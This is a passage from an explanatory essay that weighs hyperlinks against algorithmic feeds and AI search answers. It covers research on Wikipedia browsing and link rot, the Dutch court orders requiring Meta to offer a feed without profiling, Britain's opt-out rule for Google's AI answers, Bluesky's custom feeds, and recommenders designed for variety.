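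This is evidence that outlets lose credit when people find stories elsewhere, but it doesn't show that links are better than feeds at preserving that credit. Search results are a list of links, and they did worse than social media. The people in the first row had also just been on another page of the same site, so they had seen its name at least twice. Familiarity seems to matter a great deal. However, the Institute exaggerates when it says the differences almost disappear among loyal readers, because a gap of 20 percentage points remained for search.

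The study included only people who clicked through to the story. People who read only the headline in a feed have less chance to notice the source. Among people who clicked through from social media but read no more than a few lines, only 30% could name the outlet.

Links let readers check the evidence, but readers rarely use them for that. About 80% of the references on English Wikipedia include a link to the source, according to *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020). *Navigating Knowledge* (Piccardi and West, 2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, reports that people clicked on a reference about once in every 340 page loads, and once in 769 on phones. People clicked on the sources in Google's AI summaries more often than that, though the two rates don't measure quite the same thing.

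Many of these clicks probably weren't made to check a claim. Readers were more likely to click on references whose descriptions contained words such as "married" or "obituary", which suggests curiosity about people's lives. They also clicked more often on references in poor articles, perhaps because those articles hadn't told them what they wanted to know.

Still, a source can be useful even if very few people open it. At the average rate, an article with 100,000 page loads would get about 290 visits to its references, and on Wikipedia any of those readers could correct a mistake. If a post cites no source, readers can't check it this way.

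Putting links in a feed doesn't solve the problem either. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020, and found that people hadn't clicked on about 75% of the links they forwarded. Nobody has a comparable figure for bloggers, some of whom must have linked to articles they hadn't read. Part of this loss happened on the web itself. Ingram points out that many people never clicked on links even before social media, and that blogs which grew into media companies began putting their links at the bottom of stories.

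### Why two things belong together

A link also records somebody's opinion that one page is relevant to another. Derakhshan compared this with the hashtag, a label that people add to posts so that others can find every post that has it. He told Nieman Storyboard that somebody consciously picks the target of a link, whereas hashtags "classify, rather than connect".

Caulfield gave an example of how such connections can help a writer. After a shooting in Oregon, he read that American states with more guns had more mass killings. A year earlier, he would have tweeted this with a damning summary. Instead, he made a page about it in his personal wiki, a collection of about 1,000 short linked notes, and looked for other notes to connect it to. He remembered one about the "suicide belt", a group of western states with high suicide rates, and expected it to support the idea that more guns mean more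 suicides.

When he reread that note to decide how to describe the link, he found that many sociologists attribute those suicide rates to the number of white, middle-aged people in the region. States with many white men tend to have both more guns and more suicides, so his simple explanation no longer held. Having to explain how the two things were related made him less sure of his argument, and he added the complication to his description of the link.

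A recommender can find thousands of connections that no writer has thought of, but the feed shows them without explanation, and two posts may be next to each other only because their scores were similar. The closest thing in a feed to an author's link is a quote post, in which somebody shares another person's post with a comment. Quote posts record a human judgement, but they mostly connect recent posts on one platform.

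*Agency Among Agents* (2025) compares Wikipedia with Instagram's page of recommended posts, and argues that people who follow links construct meaning for themselves, while Instagram reflects their past behaviour. Its example is a reader who goes from hypertext to Ted Nelson, then to Xanadu, then to the Electric Light Orchestra. That last step presumably works because the band recorded songs for a film called *Xanadu*, so it depends on a coincidence of names. A recommender could produce equally odd suggestions. The paper does not measure what readers got out of either system.

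The value of a recorded judgement also depends on who made it. Political bloggers linked mostly to their own side, and some links were paid for. Caulfield complained that only authors can add links on the web. In Bush's memex, readers would have made most of the connections, and they could have changed what they read as well as replied to it. Feeds can't have taken this away, because the web never offered it to most people.

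### Choosing a direction

With links, readers choose where to go next and can usually go back. Wikipedia is the best place to study this because it is enormous, its pages are full of links that people wrote, and it records which pages readers load.

For *A Large-Scale Characterization of How Readers Browse Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021), the researchers analysed 6.52 billion page loads on English Wikipedia over four weeks in March 2021:

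| Where the reader came from | Share of page loads |
|---|---|
| A search engine | 47.7% |
| A link in another Wikipedia article | 35.7% |
| Unknown, including bookmarks and some apps | 12.9% |
| Other Wikipedia pages, such as the main page | 2.7% |
| Any other website | 1.0% |

More than a third of page loads still came from links between articles. That isn't far below the 43% to 46% of moves that the small browsing studies recorded between 1994 and 2005, although those studies covered the whole web. But links from other people's websites accounted for only 1%, and Facebook was the largest source even among those.

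Readers rarely followed long chains of links. According to Piccardi and West, 78% of visits consisted of one article, if a visit is a chain of articles joined by clicks. When people loaded a second article within an hour, they came back through a search engine or another outside page about 35% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with a figure that *Agency Among Agents* attributes to the Wikimedia Foundation, that about a third of sessions start with a query and turn into unstructured exploration. The two sources may define a session differently.

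The people who kept going moved further from their starting subject with each click, but much more slowly than a simulated reader who picked links at random. This was true even of sessions of up to 100 pages. Readers were more likely to stop when they reached a poor article. Long sessions were more common at night, and more often started from articles about entertainment than science or medicine.

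People also differed in how they explored. *Architectural styles of curiosity in global Wikipedia mobile app readership* (Zhou, Patankar and colleagues, 2024) studied 482,760 readers in 14 languages. It mapped the articles each reader had opened as a network, joining two articles if either linked to the other. "Hunters" had tight networks of closely related articles, and "busybodies" had loose ones covering many subjects. The study also found evidence of a third type, the "dancer", who jumps between areas that people usually keep apart.

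This shows that a linked encyclopedia suits several kinds of curiosity, but not that the links produced them. Readers used links for only 37.5% of their moves between pages. The networks also included links that nobody had clicked, so a hunter who found every article through Google could have the same network as one who clicked from page to page.

It is harder to measure what readers get from choosing. In *Feeling Wistful* (2026), participants browsed Wikipedia for 15 minutes and typically visited 15 articles. When asked to draw where they had been, they described branching trees or networks. Several said that questions had occurred to them along the way, and one described trying to answer some questions and coming up with new ones. But participants knew the study was about browsing, and it had no comparison group using a feed.

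A feed saves people the effort of choosing, which helps when they are tired or don't know what they want. They can also search, or open the profile of someone whose post they liked. Finding an earlier post again is harder because a refresh can replace the whole list, although some platforms keep a history of what users have watched.

An experiment could test whether following links makes it easier to find things again. Researchers could have one group browse Wikipedia for 15 minutes and another browse a ranked feed for the same time, then ask everyone the next day to find five things they had seen and say how they had come across them. If the Wikipedia group found four on average and the feed group found one, links would have a clear practical advantage. Equal scores would suggest that people mainly miss the feeling of having chosen what they saw.

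### An address of one's own

A writer who owns a domain name can move their site to another hosting company without changing its address, so old links and RSS subscriptions keep working. A writer with 10,000 followers on a platform can't take them to another site, and the platform can change its ranking so that only 500 of them see a typical post.

Dash compared platforms to the privately owned public spaces of New York, according to live notes on a talk, *Anil Dash on "The Web We Lost"* (2013). These spaces look more or less like parks, but they belong to a business. Developers create them in return for permission to build taller buildings.

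Of the functions people attribute to the linked web, platforms most clearly fail to replace independence, because providing it would mean giving up control over their users. But that independence was never complete, since writers still depended on a hosting company, a domain registry, and usually Google for new readers. Platforms could also interfere with outside addresses, as X did in 2023 when it delayed links to competing sites.

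Derakhshan partly admits this in his essay. In a passage quoted in *Hyperlinks and saving the web*, he wrote that when a powerful site such as Google or Facebook links to a page, it "brings it into existence". If that's right, a page that no powerful site linked to had few readers.

Post Status' *The Web We Have to Save* also quotes him as saying that the worst result of centralisation was that it made people weaker against governments and corporations. His own case is a poor example of how independence protects people, because Iran jailed him for what he wrote on a blog, and he told Nieman Storyboard that, as far as he knew, Twitter had never got anyone in Iran into trouble. He was worried about the records Facebook and Google hold of what people like and search for, which Western governments can demand and Iran's can't.

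Many people gave up their independence voluntarily. Derakhshan said in Qantara's *Iran's 'blogfather' turned Internet sceptic* that Iranians who used to have their own domain names let them expire, and that the web they left behind "has become a graveyard". A domain costs money every year and somebody has to keep the software working, while a neglected profile on a platform usually stays up for free, at least as long as the company allows it.

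### Pages that disappear

Derakhshan included durability among the old web's values. The Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* measured durability using just under a million pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, saved between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, 38% of the pages from 2013 and about a fifth of those from 2021 were gone. Across all years, 25% of the pages were gone, 16% from sites that still worked and 9% from sites that had disappeared entirely.

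These figures are, if anything, too low, because Pew counted a page as gone only if it returned one of nine definitive error codes. It would have counted a page that now shows completely different content as still there.

Links are supposed to let readers check a source or retrace a path years later, but they often break, which considerably weakens the nostalgic case for them. If a writer in 2013 made a trail of five pages on different sites, each with a 62% chance of surviving for ten years, the chance that the whole trail would still work after that time is 0.62^5, or about 9%. Berners-Lee accepted broken links so that anyone could link to anything, a decision that had nothing to do with feeds.

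People do maintain some links, though on Wikipedia 11% of reference links were dead, and 54% of articles had at least one dead reference link. Piccardi and West report that in one month of 2019, readers clicked from Wikipedia's references to the Internet Archive 882,000 times, more than to any other site. The Internet Archive is a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. Outsiders can preserve a public web page this way without asking its owner.

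Posts on platforms disappear as well. Pew collected nearly 5 million public tweets as people posted them in March and April 2023, and 18% were no longer visible by mid-June. In 60% of these cases the whole account had been deleted, suspended or made private, and in the rest the author had deleted the tweet.

Pew found that the share of tweets lost in three months matched the share of 2021 web pages lost in two years, but the two samples aren't directly comparable. Pew collected tweets as they were posted, and half of those that disappeared did so within six days. A web page had to last until Common Crawl found it, so the sample missed pages that went up and came down in the same week. Many people also delete tweets because they regret them, and not everyone would consider those deletions a loss.

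The stronger complaint about platforms is that outsiders can't find or save posts that still exist. Dash wrote in 2012 that people couldn't properly search old tweets or even their own Facebook posts, although Technorati had searched most of the social web with much worse technology. Pew could count missing tweets only because Twitter supplied a live sample. Nobody outside a platform company can make the same count for posts that only friends or group members can see. Some of those posts should stay private. But if a club that once answered questions about bicycle wheels on a public forum now answers them in a closed Facebook group, search engines and archives can't reach those answers, and the club's members may not notice any difference.

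### Is it nostalgia?

Readers objected to Dash's essay the day it came out. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Something there is that doesn't love a wall, that wants it down* (2012) wrote that Dash seemed to forget that the general public wants things to be simple. Another, in kzasada's Hacker News thread *The Web We Lost* (2012), agreed that the older web was better but said it was harder, because you had to buy a domain, choose a host, connect the two, and then pick, install and configure some software.

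By the early 2000s, people could avoid most of that by using a free blogging service. But their blog then usually sat at an address belonging to the service, so they gave up much of the independence that Dash wanted to restore. Persian speakers had an extra obstacle because, when Derakhshan started, almost no Iranian websites used Unicode, the standard that lets computers handle all the world's scripts. He had to help introduce it.

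The people who managed all this weren't typical. Only about one in six people worldwide was online in 2005, and those with more money and education were much more likely to be online. Hindman found that the most widely read political blogs belonged mainly to highly educated professionals. Dash called social networks "amazing achievements" and acknowledged that they had brought in hundreds of millions of new people.

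Feeds also suit things that links served badly. People have to decide whether to click a link from a few words, which works for an essay but less well for a ten-second joke or a photograph of a friend's baby. Someone who reads with difficulty may learn more about fixing a wheel from a video than from the retired mechanic's page. Derakhshan, however, told Maiello that going back to images was a regression, because text can carry more complex ideas and modern democracy depends on literacy. That may be true of political argument, but it is a strange standard for everything people do online, and it favours those who write well.

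He wasn't against social networks altogether. He enjoyed finally knowing who his readers were, though he worried that it made writers want to please them. He also told Maiello that a stream could be built on different values, with open algorithms that users could adjust.

Some of what these writers miss would have disappeared even if everyone had kept using links. Suppose there are 400 blogs in a language and a keen reader follows 50 of them. That reader sees an eighth of what is published, recognises most of the names, and can expect a reply from almost anybody. If the number of blogs grows to 400,000, the same 50 are one in 8,000, and no design could have preserved the old familiarity at that size. Derakhshan's list could be the starting point for Iranian readers only while one person could keep up with what was worth reading. Its disappearance also meant that one man had less say in who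 got noticed.

Other losses don't follow from growth. A platform with three billion users could let them export their posts, search old ones, and link to a source as easily as a blogger could in 2004. Companies that don't offer these features have mostly decided against them or haven't thought them worth the cost.

Wikipedia is the clearest evidence that links can work for a mass audience, since readers used them to open more than two billion articles in four weeks. But it depends on a small number of people to write and repair those links. Caulfield wrote that about 31,000 active editors maintained the English edition in 2015, and thought the rest of us should be ashamed. Even when the web was small, most people never maintained a collection of linked pages.

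## Can links and user control be restored?

Most remedies tried so far leave feeds and AI answers in place but change who controls them. European law gives users a second feed to choose from, British rules let websites keep their pages out of Google's AI answers, and the social network Bluesky lets outsiders write feeds for its users. Others have gone back to links or are trying to build recommenders designed for variety.

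### A legal right to another feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, including their recommenders. In the three articles relevant here, "profiling" means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.

- Article 25 bans "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate users or make it hard for them to choose freely.
- Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, users must be able to switch at any time with a control that is easy to reach.
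- Article 38 requires at least one option without profiling. According to DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, this duty covers only very large platforms, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 38 does not require the option to be a chronological feed, although news reports such as Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) describe it as one. A list of the country's most popular posts, the same for everyone, would also comply. In the Netflix simulation, this kind of list concentrated viewing far more than personal recommendations did.

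Facebook and Instagram already had a feed option without profiling in 2025. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, complained that Meta had hidden it behind a logo and that people who used it lost direct access to their messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them. The group sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a Dutch general election.

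On October 2, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Users have to deliberately choose the other feed, so Meta couldn't treat closing the app or moving to another section as a deliberate decision to switch back. The court thought making people choose again every time would wear them out, which also violated Article 25.

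The court gave Meta two weeks to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed when they moved around the app or reopened it, and to make the option to choose easy to reach on the home pages and Reels sections where it was hard to find. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

Meta said the work would take six to twelve months. An appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, so users didn't get the changes before the October 29 election that had made the case urgent. Meta reported that it had made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling, although roughly 4% of users had to wait until March.

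In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), Meta no longer contested the finding that it had broken the law, at least in those proceedings. It argued mainly that the matter was no longer urgent. On March 10, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, less than Meta earned from advertising in an average hour of 2024. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million.

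Neither court decided whether Meta could make the other feed less useful by removing functions from it, because Bits of Freedom complained about this but made no legal claim over it. A platform might therefore obey the order and still give people a reason to switch back.

Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Meta has also announced separate proceedings on whether it broke the DSA. Dutch users keep the new controls in the meantime, but the order doesn't apply in other EU countries. Meta argues that the European Commission should settle such questions, and Fabbri noted in July 2026 that the Commission still hadn't issued guidance on what an acceptable control should look like.

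Without guidance, a formal check can miss what users experience. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes EY auditors who inspected Facebook and found its control "directly and easily accessible". The Dutch court used almost the same words to describe what was missing. In March 2026, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, filed a complaint that YouTube has no easily accessible option without profiling (EDRi, 2026).

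### Does anyone choose it?

The platforms don't appear to have published the share of Europeans who use a feed without profiling. The Commission doesn't seem to have that figure, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research on, among other things, how often people switch to such a feed.

The closest figures come from X. About a quarter of the Americans Gauthier and colleagues recruited were already using the chronological feed, which had its own tab. Only about 2% of users had opted out of ranking in 2016, when the platform, then called Twitter, kept the opt-out setting in a submenu.

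The use of other optional tools suggests that most people leave settings alone. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a research centre, reports in *Measuring Risk* (2026) that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional feature reminding them to take a break. KGI's companion report on Snap and YouTube found that only 0.33% of teenage Snapchat users were enrolled in its main tool for parents. These figures are weak evidence about demand for another feed, since few teenagers want a reminder to stop or a parent watching. But they show that a company changes little by adding an optional tool if it keeps the same default.

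Meta could now measure the effect of the design by comparing the Netherlands with Belgium, where the court's order doesn't apply. If 15% of Dutch users and 2% of Belgians used the feed without profiling, the old controls must have been discouraging people. If both figures were 2%, most people either wouldn't want the option or wouldn't know about it.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, thinks most people are better off without a chronological feed. In remarks quoted by Social Media Today, he said Instagram had tested one several times. By his account, some people were happy with it and many forgot they had it, but on average they used Instagram less and less and became less satisfied. Their friends got fewer likes and messages as a result, and then used the app less too.

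If the unpublished tests were sound, that is a serious argument against making everyone's feed chronological. It is a much weaker argument against letting people choose a chronological feed, because those who were happy with one in Instagram's tests are the most likely to choose it. A right to choose has a bigger limitation, which is that switching ranking off on X didn't undo its effects on people's opinions, because they kept following the accounts it had led them to.

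The European Commission may eventually act on default settings. In February 2026, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, and its announcement listed the "highly personalised recommender system" among the features at fault. It reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram in July. If final decisions forced these companies to change what people see before they adjust any settings, the change would reach far more users than the Dutch order has.

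### Keeping pages out of AI answers

Website owners have asked for a way to stay out of Google's AI answers without disappearing from its search results.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has required Google to allow this. Its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on June 3, obliges Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their pages in generative AI and to explain clearly how it uses them. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI answers, according to the CMA's announcement. *The Tiger Awakes*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that Google can't lower a site's ranking in ordinary results for opting out. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* uses "publisher" for anyone who puts content on the web, so the rule covers a hobbyist's page about bicycle wheels as well as a newspaper.

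At the end of 2026, Google has only partly built these controls. Site owners can remove a whole domain from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, which takes a day or two, according to PPC Land (2026). They can't yet remove single pages, but the CMA gave Google until March 3, 2027 to make that possible. A separate setting covers the training of Google's models. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google can't feasibly remove pages it has already used for training.

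The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' pages for AI answers without paying them fairly or letting them refuse. The investigation has no legal deadline. In the United States, a federal judge dismissed claims against Google by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*.

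A site that opts out of AI answers loses any visitors it was getting from them. Google says it doesn't use the choice in ranking ordinary results, according to TechYes' *Google search ai overviews uk cma publisher opt out* (2026). But Google can usually still write the answer from another site's page.

Pew's click rates give a rough idea of what this costs. They were 8% for ordinary results and 1% for cited sources when Google showed a summary, and 15% for ordinary results when it didn't. Suppose a site gets a fifth of each kind of click:

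| What happens over 1,000 searches | Visits from ordinary results | Visits from the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site stays in | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| This site opts out alone | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Every site opts out and the summary disappears | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The figure of 30 is probably too high, because Google tends to add summaries to searches that would attract fewer clicks anyway. Still, a site that leaves on its own loses visits, even though sites would gain if they all left. Publishers can't easily agree to do that, because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

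Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how Google's new control affects publishers' traffic. PPC Land cites two studies of an older practice, blocking AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. One found that visits to publishers that did this fell by 23%, or 14% when it counted only human readers, and the other found a drop of about 7%. Neither study is much help in estimating the new control's effect, because the control doesn't block other companies' crawlers. The publishers that blocked crawlers may also have been doing badly already.

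The CMA replies that the right to refuse helps publishers negotiate payment. About 400 publishers, including The Washington Post and the Financial Times, have joined Google's pilot for licensing news to its AI products, but that doesn't show that the British rule got them better terms. To use the right as leverage, a publisher also has to be able to withstand any loss of traffic. People Inc. says it might block Google entirely, which is a credible threat because Google supplied only 25% of its traffic in early 2026, down from more than half two years before. A small travel blog that still depends on Google can't credibly threaten the same.

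Giving publishers more control also doesn't give users more search engines to choose from. KGI (2026) objected that the CMA's proposals would do little to help rival search engines get the data and distribution they need.

### Feeds that anyone can write

Bluesky is a network of short posts that resembles the old Twitter. Since 2023, anyone has been able to write a feed there and offer it to everyone else. Researchers call this kind of independent service "middleware", because it sits between the platform and its users. A feed about bicycle repair would work like this:

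1. Its creator writes a rule, such as "posts that mention wheel truing" or "posts by these 50 mechanics".
2. A server run by the creator, or by a hosting service, listens to Bluesky's public stream of posts and stores those that fit the rule.
3. A user finds the feed and pins it next to Bluesky's own feeds.
4. Whenever the user opens it, Bluesky sends the user's account identifier to the server.
5. The server sends back a list of posts in order, and Bluesky displays them.

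Bluesky puts no limits on what the list contains. The creator can ignore the identifier and show everyone the same posts, or use it to look up whom the user follows.

Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, describe a feed they built that shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. Between March and September 2025, it averaged 1,029 users a day without advertising. About half of the people who got past the first five visits barely returned after a week, but the rest were still using it almost as often four months later. Users also interacted more with posts about research after they started using the feed, though it isn't necessarily the cause, because they may have become more interested in research at the same time.

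A thousand people is only about 0.1% of Bluesky's daily users. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that the network has over 45 million accounts and more than 100,000 custom feeds. Neither figure shows how many people use custom feeds.

Zhou and colleagues analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. The creators were unpaid hobbyists, and some paid for servers. They got little feedback and had less data than Bluesky on how people respond to posts. Most feeds just match keywords. In 2024, one outside tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of them, so a system meant to spread control among thousands of people relied heavily on one service.

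Independent feeds favor some authors over others. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) repeatedly recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 feeds and looked for posts with identical text by different authors, published at about the same time. In 33% of these sets, one copy appeared in the feed while another didn't. Authors new to a feed did worse. Even when they had more followers than the other author, they lost 74% of direct comparisons.

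Being new lowered an author's score by 0.061 on a scale where first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and tenth as 1/10. That is roughly the difference between sixth place and ninth or tenth. Some of this is probably deliberate, since certain feeds only accept authors on the creator's list. A blogroll also favoured people its author already knew. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that thousands of feeds will give unknown writers an equal chance. The study doesn't show whether people who use custom feeds see a wider range of posts than they would otherwise.

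Critics of middleware doubt that volunteers can match a large company's recommender and worry about sending personal data to many small operators. But one clear benefit of Bluesky's openness is that researchers can build a feed, assign different versions of it to willing users and publish the results without the platform's permission, which they needed for the 2020 experiments on Facebook.

ActivityPub is an older open standard that lets separate social networks exchange posts. Mastodon, the best-known service that uses it, consists of thousands of independently run servers, so estimates of its size depend on what those servers report. Mastodon shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. People can move to another server and keep their followers, which restores some of the independence bloggers had with their own domain names. Choosing a feed is harder, because ActivityPub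 limits people to personal filters and their server's policies, according to Zhou and colleagues.

### Going back to links

RSS never stopped working, and many blogs and news sites still offer it. Podcast apps use it to find new episodes. People who read through RSS are hard to count because a reading service can fetch a file once and pass it on to thousands of subscribers, while the site's owner sees only one request.

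E-mail newsletters restore part of the same arrangement. The writer picks the links, every subscriber gets the same ones, and the writer can take the list of addresses to another company. Substack announced in March 2025 that it had passed five million paid subscriptions. But newsletters send publishers relatively few readers. Roughly 10% of page views on Chartbeat's sites arrive without a referrer, and visits from e-mail programs are only part of that share. Newsletters aren't fully independent either, since an e-mail provider can sort them into a folder that the reader never opens.

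Several search engines focus on small sites. Marginalia, a project by the Swedish programmer Viktor Lofgren, favours non-commercial pages with plenty of text. Kagi, which charges for searches, maintains a public list of personal blogs and includes their recent posts in its results.

A search engine can also favour small sites by changing where PageRank's random surfer jumps. Brin and Page pointed out in 1998 that the jumps could go to a chosen page or group of pages instead of anywhere on the web. In the earlier example with three pages, B was the least important. If every jump goes to B, the scores become:

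| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to any page | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |
| Jumps only to B | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.384 |

B gains, while A and C lose the jumps they used to get. C loses much less than A because B links to it and passes on part of its gain. On a web of billions of pages, random jumps give each page almost nothing, so a little-known page with a link from a chosen site would usually gain more than it lost. An engine that sent its jumps to a few thousand good personal sites would therefore tend to raise the rankings of the small sites they link to, including ones the engine's owner had never heard of. Somebody would still have to choose those personal sites, as editors did for the old web directories, and would have blind spots as those editors did.

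These tools can be useful even if most people never use them. A writer with 2,000 newsletter subscribers has a real audience, and a good search engine for small sites could help someone find the retired mechanic's page. But the tools' reach is small, and links from other websites supplied only 1% of Wikipedia's page loads in 2021. The tools can't replace the visitors that a business needs to pay its staff.

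### Recommenders with a different aim

Platforms could also keep their recommenders and change what they optimise. Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, tested a film recommender that lets users ask for more variety. The software groups films with similar descriptions and finds the three groups the user has watched most. With the variety setting on, a list of ten contains four films from those groups and six from others.

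These are the results for lists of ten, using 50 films from each person's history:

| Method | Similarity of films in the list | Relevance | People with at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 0.37 | 0.34 | 80% |
| Popular films | 0.36 | 0.18 | 63% |
| New design, variety off | 0.34 | 0.00 | 3% |
| New design, variety on | 0.26 | 0.00 | 2% |

A hit is a film that the person had rated at least four out of five and that was withheld from the software. The relevance score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to hits near the top of the list.

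The new design produced more varied lists but lost almost all the relevance. Relevance was already close to zero with the variety setting off, so that setting didn't cause the loss. The software picks films at random within each group, and with 20,000 films it will seldom pick one the person has rated. The test also penalizes variety, because it can't count a film that someone would have loved but never came across. A more useful experiment would start with collaborative filtering and replace two or three of its ten suggestions.

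Bianchi reports that 72.7% of long-term users simulated by an AI model preferred the more varied lists when each list had five items. For lists of ten, the figure was 60.8%, and simulated users with short histories preferred the less varied lists. Real people would have to use such a system for some weeks before anyone could say whether they liked it.

Instagram's Your Algorithm takes a more direct approach by letting people adjust the topics in their feeds. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* predicts that many people will say they want this but few will use it, because they expect an app to work out their interests for them. The philosophical paper *Recommended Selves* (2026) accepts that people ignore the controls they have now, but notes that the evidence comes from weak controls, such as a "see fewer posts like this" button. People might make more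 use of a recommender they could talk to, or one they chose from an organisation they trust.

A company might not want to adopt a design even if its users liked it. KGI found that TikTok's leadership at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%. A recommender that cut use from an hour to 50 minutes would have failed that test, even if it left people happier. Researchers can reorder a feed in the user's browser without the company's cooperation, but their software can only rearrange posts that the platform has already chosen to send.
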